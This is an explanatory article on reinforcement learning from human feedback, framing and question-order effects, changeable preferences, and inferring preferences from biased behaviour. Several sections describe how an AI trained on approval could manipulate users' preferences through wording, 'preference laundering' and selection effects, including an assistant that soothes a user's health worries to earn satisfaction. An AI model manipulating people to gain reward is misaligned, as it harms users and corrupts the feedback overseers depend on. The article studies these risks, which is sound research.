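# Framing, Changeable Values and Manipulation in Learning from Human Feedback

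## How AI systems learn from choices and ratings, and how framing changes the answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Chatbot developers rely on it because qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to write as a formula but fairly easy to recognise in an example. People paid as annotators compare or rate outputs, and the developers train the system to produce more of what the annotators liked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call RLHF the dominant approach to aligning large language models with human values.

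Learning from human feedback works as intended only if people have preferences about the outputs and the annotation task reveals them. Survey researchers and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people's answers can change a lot depending on a question's wording, its order and the form of reply it asks for. As a result, it may be unclear which answer counts as a person's preference, and a system rewarded for favorable answers may get more reward by changing the people who give them.

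### From comparisons to a training target

RLHF usually runs in three stages. First, an annotator reads a request and two candidate replies and marks the better one (in some schemes, the annotator rates a single reply instead). The developers then use these answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts, as a number, how highly people would rate a reply. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score highly on the reward model. In this last stage the reward model replaces the annotators, and its scores reflect both the good judgments and the mistakes in their answers.

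Choices are not numbers, so something has to turn one into the other. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write rA and rB for the scores of outputs A and B. The probability that an annotator picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is one half. A 1-point lead for A raises it to about 73 percent, and a 2-point lead to about 88 percent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the model by searching for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. If A wins three comparisons in four, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

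In words, the assumption is that every output has a fixed score and that people rank outputs by those scores, with some random error. The formula has no term for the question, the order of the replies, the phrasing of the instructions or what the annotator read a minute earlier. If any of these consistently sways the answers, the fitting procedure will attribute the effect to the outputs.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide the assumptions behind learning from human feedback into three claims: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling people's answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Many researchers have recently disputed the third claim, arguing that disagreement can reflect real differences in values. The older experiments described next bear on the first two.

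### How the question changes the answer

The best-known case comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave students short questionnaires in class. In one problem, students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 percent chose Program A.

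Another group got the same problem with the outcomes counted as deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The consequences are the same as in the first version, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, but this time 78 percent chose the gamble. This is a framing effect, a change in answer caused by how equivalent options are described or presented. Tversky and Kahneman also found reversals in choices about money, with both real and hypothetical stakes.

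Different people read the two versions of the disease problem, so it shows that a group's answers shifted, not that any individual contradicted themselves. Ten years earlier, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had found individual contradictions in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the other had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each.

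If both tasks draw on the same underlying values, a person should put a higher price on the bet he chooses. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, yet 127 of the 173 (73 percent) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83 percent of the students never showed it.

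Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people handle the information differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with a wider range of bets, supports this. People chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, compared with 34 percent when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss made no such difference to prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices. The form of the answer also matters. In this experiment people named the most they would pay for a bet, and predicted reversals were less common than in the first experiment, although 46 of the 66 people analysed still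 made them at a higher rate than the opposite kind.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain these inconsistencies and found that a single hidden preference plus random error could not produce them. The idea they tested is close to the one behind the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed that a share p of responses rests on a true preference for the safe bet, the same in both tasks, and that people sometimes misreport it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Under these assumptions, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the observed answers. It came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, which is impossible because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. Even at that limit, the two kinds of inconsistency should be equally frequent, but in the first experiment one made up 42.5 percent of all responses and the other 3.1 percent.

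The effect persisted even with money at stake and careful instruction. In the third experiment, 14 men played the bets for cash after long individual briefings and three rounds of practice and reconsideration. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. The experimenter then interviewed those eleven and pressed them to be consistent. If mild persuasion failed, he described a trick he could play on them. He would sell a man the long shot at the price the man had named, swap it for the safe bet the man said he preferred, buy that back at its lower price, and start again, keeping the difference each time. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the trick. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers were how they really felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later reported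 the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

A survey on press freedom suggests that framing can affect opinions on public affairs as well as choices between gambles. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) dates the survey to 1948, though retellings sometimes give 1950, the year Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published it. Asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home, 37 percent of Americans said yes, compared with 73 percent of those who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Support for admitting American reporters was about 90 percent when that question came first and about 66 percent when it came second.

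The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just demanded access for their own reporters find it awkward to refuse the other side. Stark and colleagues explain that, on this account, the effect requires people who accept the norm, prefer one party to the other, and think of the norm only when the second question brings it to mind. The effect should therefore vary over time, and a repeat in 1980 did find a considerably smaller shift. Stark and colleagues tested a related question, about political donations by unions and businesses, rather than the reporters question itself. As part of a study in 12 countries, they found the order effect where those conditions held.

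A large study also replicated two of these three findings. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including the disease problem and the reporters question, the American version of which replaced the Soviet bloc with North Korea. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between those inside and outside the United States, though most of the samples came from rich Western societies.

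The reporters survey shows how such answers would affect a reward model. We can treat "admit the Communist reporters" and "keep them out" as two outputs, and count everyone who did not say yes as choosing to keep them out. Fitted to people who got the question about Communist reporters first, the Bradley-Terry formula scores admission about 0.5 below exclusion. Fitted to the others, it scores admission about 1 point above. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, admission leads by 0.2, a mild preference that matches neither set of answers. The public's apparent preference therefore depends on the proportion of people who got each questionnaire.

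### Preferences built while answering

Paul Slovic drew a general conclusion from findings of this kind in a 1995 paper on what he called the construction of preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise him, he argued that people form a preference when asked, from whichever considerations the question makes salient, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. A preference constructed this way depends partly on the elicitation, meaning the question together with its wording, order and interface. An American in 1948 might have cared about press freedom, fair dealing and keeping Soviet agents out, with no settled view of how to weigh them against each other, and the earlier question brought fair dealing to mind.

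A constructed preference is shifted in the direction the question favours, so collecting ten thousand more answers to the same question only measures the shift more precisely. Random errors, by contrast, fall on both sides of the true value and cancel out as answers accumulate.

A constructed preference also differs from having no opinion, because it reveals which considerations matter to a person once they come to mind. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several issues people's answers months apart were close to random, and concluded that many had no attitude for the survey to measure. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, but such non-attitudes reveal nothing about what they value.

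*Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) found a pattern that fits this distinction in later data on the reporters question. Asking first about Russian reporters lowered support for admitting American ones only among people who had just opposed letting the Russians in. Those people seem to have reasoned from their previous answer rather than picked replies at random. On two other topics, though, Smith found large order effects among people in the middle of an attitude scale, and he suspected that many of them had no fixed attitude. The evidence was thin, since the middle group voted less than average on only one of the two topics, and he called his explanation "plausible, but unproven".

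Ghafouri and colleagues admit that the line between having no preference and constructing one is blurry in practice. Their rule of thumb is to look at the item's content. If an annotator gives very different ratings to a routine greeting, there was probably no preference, but if the item raises real considerations that conflict, the annotator is more likely constructing one. They propose showing people the same item in different sessions, with the wording and order changed, to see which answers stay the same. These checks would miss the difference between an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who reads it as "emotionally supportive", because both have stable preferences, though about different things.

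Preference data can still be useful despite these problems. If someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts because different contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can count as a weak preference for A and that training on it is defensible. They object that surface wording or the order of presentation could produce the same 75 percent, and the formula returns a gap of 1.1 either way. They also grant that many annotation tasks involve one clearly better reply, where people's preferences are probably stable. The classic experiments used questions about Cold War journalists and casino bets, which differ from a choice between two drafts of an email, so measuring how much framing affects real training data requires other evidence.

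### Which answer counts, and who can change it

The 1948 respondents' answers split without anyone pressuring them. The figures of 37 and 73 percent both came from sincere replies to a fair question, and a larger sample would only have confirmed them. Anyone who wants to act on what those people prefer has to decide whether to favor the answer given after thinking about both countries, favor the unprompted one, or take some average of the two. This problem of interpretation would arise even if the system learning from the answers could not affect anyone.

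The other problem is who controls the circumstances in which people answer. A pollster who wanted a yes in 1948 only had to ask about American reporters first. An AI system trained on approval can end up in a similar position, because its own words are part of what people respond to. A reply about disease policy can give the number of people saved or the number who die, and in a long conversation the system's earlier messages can influence the user much as an earlier survey question does. If one phrasing gets higher ratings, training makes that phrasing more likely, even if nobody intends it.

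Influence here means any change, good or bad, that the system causes in a person's preferences or judgements. For example, a chatbot that points out an error in someone's tax return influences them, and they would normally be glad of it. Manipulation is influence that works in an objectionable way, and people disagree about which ways are objectionable.

Solving one problem may not solve the other. Suppose everyone agreed to count only answers given after hearing both questions. That would settle the reporters case, but a system rewarded for those answers could still gain by changing what people say after hearing both.

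## The argument that values which depend on circumstances can be manipulated

*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, draws a conclusion about machines from the reporters survey. Armstrong thinks that most respondents had only soft attachments to press freedom and to their country, and that it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one. He calls their values underdetermined because the facts about these people do not settle a single answer.

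Armstrong later defined his terms in *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018). Values are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict, such as wanting to enjoy food and wanting to be thin. They are underdefined when the person has no strong opinion and the phrasing of a question can greatly change the answer. They are changeable when they shift with social pressure, a new role in life or new information. They are manipulable when a capable person or machine can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction. Values could be changeable without anyone being able to steer them, so the argument has to show that changeable values are also manipulable.

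### The argument and the dilemma

Armstrong's own version takes only a couple of sentences. Spelled out for a system that learns from people's answers, it goes like this:

1. People's answers about what they value depend on contingent facts, meaning facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as which question came first.
2. Those answers define the target that the learner maximises.
3. The learner's actions can change some of the contingent facts.
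4. A learner that maximises the target can therefore gain by choosing the facts.

Armstrong presents a dilemma in which values can be manipulated if they depend on contingent facts, but are underdetermined if those facts are removed. The soft attachments of the 1948 respondents, for example, do not settle an answer without a particular question order, so a system told to maximise those people's values would have nothing definite to maximise.

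The dilemma does not cover contingent facts that the learner cannot influence. For example, last year's survey answers depended on question order, but a system cannot change them now. Developers could define the target by such facts, but they would have to decide which ones to use, and different choices would give different values. Armstrong accepts this, and writes that making human values rigorous "is not value-free". He gives the example of whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values, which he treats as something to decide. One commenter suggested that AI systems should instead present the world to people in ways they would approve of. Armstrong replied that choosing how to do that amounts to choosing among their values.

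### How the mix of frames sets the ranking

Much can depend on such a choice. Suppose annotators compare outputs A and B under one of two wordings of the instructions, frame 1 or frame 2. In frame 1, 70 percent choose A, and in frame 2, 40 percent do. If a share p of all the answers favours A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a fitted score gap rA − rB of ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Share of data from frame 1 | Share choosing A | Fitted gap rA − rB |
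|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

A ranks first only if more than a third of the data comes from frame 1. Whoever chooses how much data comes from each frame therefore determines the ranking, even though every annotator answers sincerely and the fitting procedure works as designed.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account of how hidden context affects reward models. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model does not receive as input. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others, so with two outputs the majority choice ranks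 first.

With three outputs, the majority choice can lose. In the mix where A beats B only 46 percent of the time, adding an output C that loses to A 90 percent of the time and to B 60 percent of the time raises A's average win rate to 68 percent and B's to 57 percent. A then ranks above B, although most people prefer B. Choosing which other outputs to include is therefore another way to set the ranking.

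Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which hurts the minority who need it. The hidden context here is the customer's income, which a chatbot can hardly change, whereas wording is much easier to change.

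### How well each step holds

The older experiments are good evidence that answers depend on contingent facts, and later research adds more of these facts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they view risk. People also come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through goals and identity to abstract values such as security and benevolence, which are relatively persistent.

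Whether people's answers define the training target depends on the training method. In RLHF they do, because developers fit the reward model to them. A developer who treats answers as evidence of an underlying preference rejects the claim that they define the target, but then needs a way to tell which answers reflect that preference and which distort it. While a fitted reward model stays fixed, the system cannot alter the answers used to fit it. It can influence new answers, however, if the developer collects them from people who have spent months talking to it.

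How far a learner can change the relevant facts is partly conjecture. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what we should say if a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing turned out to be the same thing. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes, but he thinks an AI might, and his only evidence is that people have fallen in love in less time. The argument holds even if a learner has much less influence than this. In the example above, raising frame 1 from a fifth of the data to just over a third reverses the ranking, and a chatbot's wording is part of its output. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also warns that a system which learns one person's preferences learns which framings work best on that person. It could then gradually shift their wishes towards commercially or politically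 valuable ends, which the paper calls preference laundering.

The conclusion also requires that some preferences be easier to earn reward from than others, which the numbered steps do not state. A system that scored equally well whatever people wanted would gain nothing by changing what they want. The assumption is plausible, since a user who is happy with a vague summary is easier to please than one who checks every figure. However, the learner could not detect this difference from comparisons within a single frame. A gap of 0.85 means that people in frame 1 prefer A to B, but it does not show whether they are more satisfied overall than people in frame 2. Ratings can show this, and so can comparisons between two replies that each carry their own framing, as is usual when a chatbot writes both.

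### Firm values and changing contexts

Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, found that people who were more committed to their opinions did not consistently shift less when a question was reworded. They used 27 experiments in American national surveys from 1974 to 1984. They gave random halves of each sample different versions of a question, then asked everyone how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. Of 31 comparisons, the less committed people shifted more in 15 and the more committed in 16. Many people would still object that wording moves only the opinions nobody cares much about. Armstrong partly agrees. He expects, as survey researchers long assumed, that people will shift little on what they identify as their core values and most on the issues they have thought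 about least.

In one of the experiments, more people said that the United States should not "allow" speeches against democracy than said that it should "forbid" them. The difference was 17 points among those who were very certain of their view and 19 points among those who found the issue difficult. A first experiment on abortion found the expected larger shift among people who were less certain, at 28 points compared with 10 among the certain, but three repeats found no reliable difference. The one consistent exception was questions that offered a middle option, such as keeping marijuana penalties as they were. The less committed moved to that option more often in all three tests.

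The abortion effect has also lasted. Stark and colleagues asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. When they first asked about a likely birth defect, support was about 10 points lower in one American sample and about 20 points lower in two German samples, but it barely changed in Japan.

These surveys measured opinions on policy and relied on people's own reports of how sure they were. They do not show that anyone's deepest commitments change with the wording, but they do show that keeping only the answers people feel sure about is not a reliable way to avoid framing effects. Abstract values may well be stable, as Kanwal and Tran's layers suggest, but annotators judge particular replies, and a particular reply can bring one value into conflict with another.

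Another objection is that it is sensible for values to change with circumstances. zulupineapple, a commenter on Armstrong's 2018 essay, gave the example of someone who cares more about food than weight, then gets fat, has health problems and starts to care more about weight. The commenter also suggested that people waver mainly because they cannot foresee consequences, and that someone who could live with each option for a while would be much harder to sway. Armstrong replied that "changeable" covers more than context-dependence, since people can also change the values themselves in response to experience or social pressure. Learning from experience is surely reasonable, but that defence does not apply to the two framings of A and B, where the wording changes and nobody learns anything new about either.

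The technical version of this objection is that a good model can include the context. If developers record the frame and fit separate scores for each, the conflict disappears, with A leading by 0.85 in frame 1 and trailing by 0.41 in frame 2. When nobody has recorded the context, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues can help detect it. The method estimates a range of possible scores for each output, and a wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the answers. They tried it on chatbot data that combined ratings made under two sets of instructions, one to prefer helpful and honest replies and the other to prefer replies that did not go along with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without access to the instructions.

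Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that a model can include everything in a person's state of mind that affects their evaluations and still leave open which frame's answer should count. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A model could predict both requests perfectly without showing which one to follow. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits, and Alice may end up truly satisfied. Including the context can even make it easier to steer people, because a record of how their approval varies with the frame also shows which frame will win it.

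### Steering without a plan

A system's horizon is the number of future steps over which it adds up reward when it plans or is trained. Many systems have a short horizon, but a single step is enough for some kinds of influence. For example, a reply that frames a choice favourably and earns a good rating is rewarded at once, so the argument can apply even to a system that does not plan weeks ahead to change someone.

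Slower influence can also arise without foresight. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with some very simple learners. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point on the current turn and raised it by a full point on the next. Because the learner was designed to maximize only its score on the current turn, it should always have defected, and ordinary versions nearly always did.

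Krueger and colleagues then ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation often took over. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to collect more points, so the procedure copied them, even though none had started to look ahead. A different learning method gave a similar result without copying. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, because its current choice was correlated with the previous choice that had set up its reward.

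Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Copying the most accurate recommenders made users' interests drift faster and further, though only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. They had built some drift into the simulation, so the finding is that selection increased it. These were toy systems, and the result does not show that a commercial chatbot behaves this way. Still, a company applies a similar kind of selection when it tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best ratings after a month.

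Steering can be deliberate or selected. In deliberate steering, a person or a system picks a frame because of its expected effect on the answers. In selected steering, training keeps whatever behaviour got good ratings, including behaviour that got them by changing the answers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between incentive and intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the system's reward in training. The system has intent, in the paper's sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have too little data or capacity to find it.

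The two frames can illustrate selection. Suppose a system always recommends A and at first uses frame 1 a fifth of the time. Suppose also that people approve at the rates given earlier, and that each round of training makes a wording more common in proportion to its approval. The ratio of frame 1 to frame 2 then grows by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75, per round, so frame 1's share rises from 20 percent to 30 percent after one round and 43 percent after two. If developers fit a new reward model to answers collected in that mix, it ranks A first, although A trailed at the start and nobody planned the change. Real training is messier, but a search of such a system for a plan to influence people would find none.

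Researchers have responded to the problem in four ways. Some hold that a stable preference lies beneath the shifting answers and that better methods can recover it. Others, including Armstrong in later work, think there is no ready-made preference and that a procedure must determine one. A third group would design the learning process so that the learner gains nothing by influencing people. A fourth group thinks influence is unavoidable and that the training objective must therefore specify which preferences count, such as those Alice had when she asked for help with her diet or those she had after the assistant talked her out of worrying.

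## First view: a stable preference lies beneath the answers and can be recovered

People often act against their own aims, and others can usually tell. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish on time but misjudged how long the work would take, as people commonly do. Nobody concludes that the student wanted to lose sleep and hand the paper in late.

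On the first view, annotators likewise have preferences about outputs and report them with error, so someone with a good enough model of the errors can infer the preferences from the answers. If this is right, the 37 and 73 percent in the reporters survey are two distorted measurements of the same underlying attitude. A system would also gain nothing by changing what people say, because its target would be the underlying preference, but only if the error model accounts for the system's own effect on the answers.

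Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings measure preferences when annotators agree on what they are judging, already hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Error models are meant for cases where people have stable views but their answers distort those views.

### Random error

The simplest error model treats mistakes as random. AI researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, a form of what economists call random utility, in which people choose better options more often but not always. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula and multiplies the gap between the two options' utilities by a number α, which measures how reliably a person picks the better one. At α = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and when α is large the person almost never errs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes reward modelling as estimating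 a hidden utility from noisy comparisons. The comparisons reveal only the product of α and the utility gap. Someone who picks A over B 75 percent of the time could have a gap of 1.1 and an α of 1, or a gap of 2.2 and an α of 0.5.

Developers can give each annotator a separate α. Suppose that on pairs with a gap of 1, one annotator picks the better reply 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent. Their α values are then about 2.2 and 0.4, and the second annotator's answers count for much less. But the model learns which reply is better from the annotators as a group, so a careful person with unusual values gets a low α, just as a careless person would. Estimating separate utilities for each annotator would avoid this, but it would require enough answers from each person to estimate both their values and their errors.

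A noise-robust reward model can instead allow for slips, such as clicking the wrong button. If annotators record the opposite of their judgement 10 percent of the time and A wins 75 percent of recorded comparisons, A's true share is (0.75 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or about 81 percent. The fitted reward gap rises from 1.1 to about 1.5. As long as people slip less than half the time, this correction never changes which output scores higher.

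Framing can change which output leads, as when A received 70 percent under one wording and 40 percent under the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic also calculated that random error around a single preference could not produce the reversals they observed. The view therefore needs models of systematic error.

### Models of a particular bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such a model for temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They kept Boltzmann choice but multiplied the value of a future reward by 1 / (1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts the future. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110.

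The simulated people in the model walk around a small grid of restaurants. A "naive" walker does not foresee that she will change her mind. She sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the store. Evans and colleagues then used the model to infer what led a walker to take a given route. They gave starting probabilities to different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and levels of noise, and used Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explained the route.

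In one test, a walker ate at a donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model that doesn't account for temptation would infer that the walker prefers donuts. The paper's model, which does, assigned a 59 percent probability to the walker preferring the cafe, because the walker had taken the long way round to get there. That route is hard to explain unless the walker was avoiding temptation.

The 59 percent figure depends on the starting assumptions, and it rose when Evans and colleagues assumed that very noisy walkers were less common. To check the model, they showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, people who were not told what the walker knew gave several reasonable explanations for a single walk. They mentioned ordinary tastes and false beliefs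 more often than temptation, suggesting for instance that the walker did not know a nearer donut store was open.

A known bias can sometimes make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one the person wants more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can infer the preference from this choice, but only if they know that the person is an optimist.

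In more recent work, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer the goals of someone whose mistakes fade with experience. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero or that the learner's behaviour settles into Boltzmann choice. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

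### Adding a frame term and removing it

A framing effect can be handled in the same way. Developers record which frame each annotator saw, add a term for it to the model, and delete the term before they use the scores. Written in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, the model for frame f is

log-odds of A = (rA − rB) + bf

In the earlier example, the log-odds were +0.85 in frame 1 and −0.41 in frame 2. These two measurements depend on three unknowns, the gap and the two frame terms. The data determine the difference between the frame terms, which is 1.25, but not their zero point.

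| Assumption | Frame 1 term | Frame 2 term | Corrected gap rA − rB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 is neutral | 0 | −1.25 | +0.85 |
| Frame 2 is neutral | +1.25 | 0 | −0.41 |
| The frames distort equally in opposite directions | +0.63 | −0.63 | +0.22 |

All three rows reproduce the 70 and 40 percent exactly, but A leads in two of them and B leads in the third. Adding more annotators would not show which row is right.

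For the correction to work, developers need to know which features of the situation are distortions and which are reasons. They need to have recorded those features and varied them independently of the outputs. They also need to know whether a frame shifts every comparison by the same amount, and what an undistorted answer would look like.

Sometimes they can know all this. Suppose frame 1 means that A appears first on the screen and frame 2 means that B does. Position is not a reason to prefer a reply, and swapping the replies should reverse any advantage it gives. These assumptions lead to the third row, with a true gap of 0.22 and a bonus of 0.63 for appearing first. The same symmetry does not hold between describing a policy by lives saved and by deaths, or between answering the question about Communist reporters first and second.

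*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version of this method that the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for medicine. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical health risks, somewhat inconsistently. The doctor fits a model to the answers, with terms for the patient's dislike of losses and distorted sense of probability, then replaces both with the values that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, treats as unbiased. Because these unbiased values come from the theory, a doctor who rejected it as the standard would have no reason to make that replacement.

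### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one approach is to learn them from behaviour as well. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation, where they knew the true rewards. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Every type also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

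A neural network learned how these people turned rewards into moves, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards from the moves. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume people plan perfectly | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn how people plan from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
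| Start from perfect planning, then learn planning and rewards together | 86% |
| Learn planning and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When people planned perfectly, an exact model of planning earned 98 percent of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87 percent. When the moves were noisy, the same exact model earned only 9 percent because its error model was wrong.

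The method that learned everything from scratch also predicted behaviour best. On new grids it predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the method that started from perfect planning. A developer who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The simulations were simple and used no human data, and Shah and colleagues expected better networks to narrow the gap with exact planning. But learning from scratch fails for a mathematical reason that better networks would not fix.

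### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a person's behaviour using a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person values each outcome. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

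Take someone who always picks A over B. At least three pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice | What would serve the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | A | B |
| Indifferent: picks A whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | A | Either |

The pairs predict the same choice, but a system that tried to help would act differently depending on which pair it accepted. The same construction works for any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

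Noisy choices have the same problem. If someone picks A 75 percent of the time, their choices fit a gap of 1.1 with α = 1, but they fit a gap of −1.1 with α = −1 equally well. The second reading describes a person who usually picks the worse option. In the model with slips, a slip rate of 90 percent with the gap reversed fits exactly as well as a slip rate of 10 percent with the original gap. Developers rule out these readings before they see any data by requiring α to be positive or slips to be rare.

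When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three kinds of pair in the table are close to this minimum, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of them. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so even the correct pair has an opposite that is about as simple.

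They also conjecture that the correct pair is probably more complex than the pairs in the table, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name. They sketch a proof that the problem remains even if a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

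### Which assumptions would be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann think that inferring preferences may still be possible. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they specify which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer the rest from data. Simulations by Shah and colleagues support this, since starting from perfect planning, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly rational, raised the score from 3 to 86 percent.

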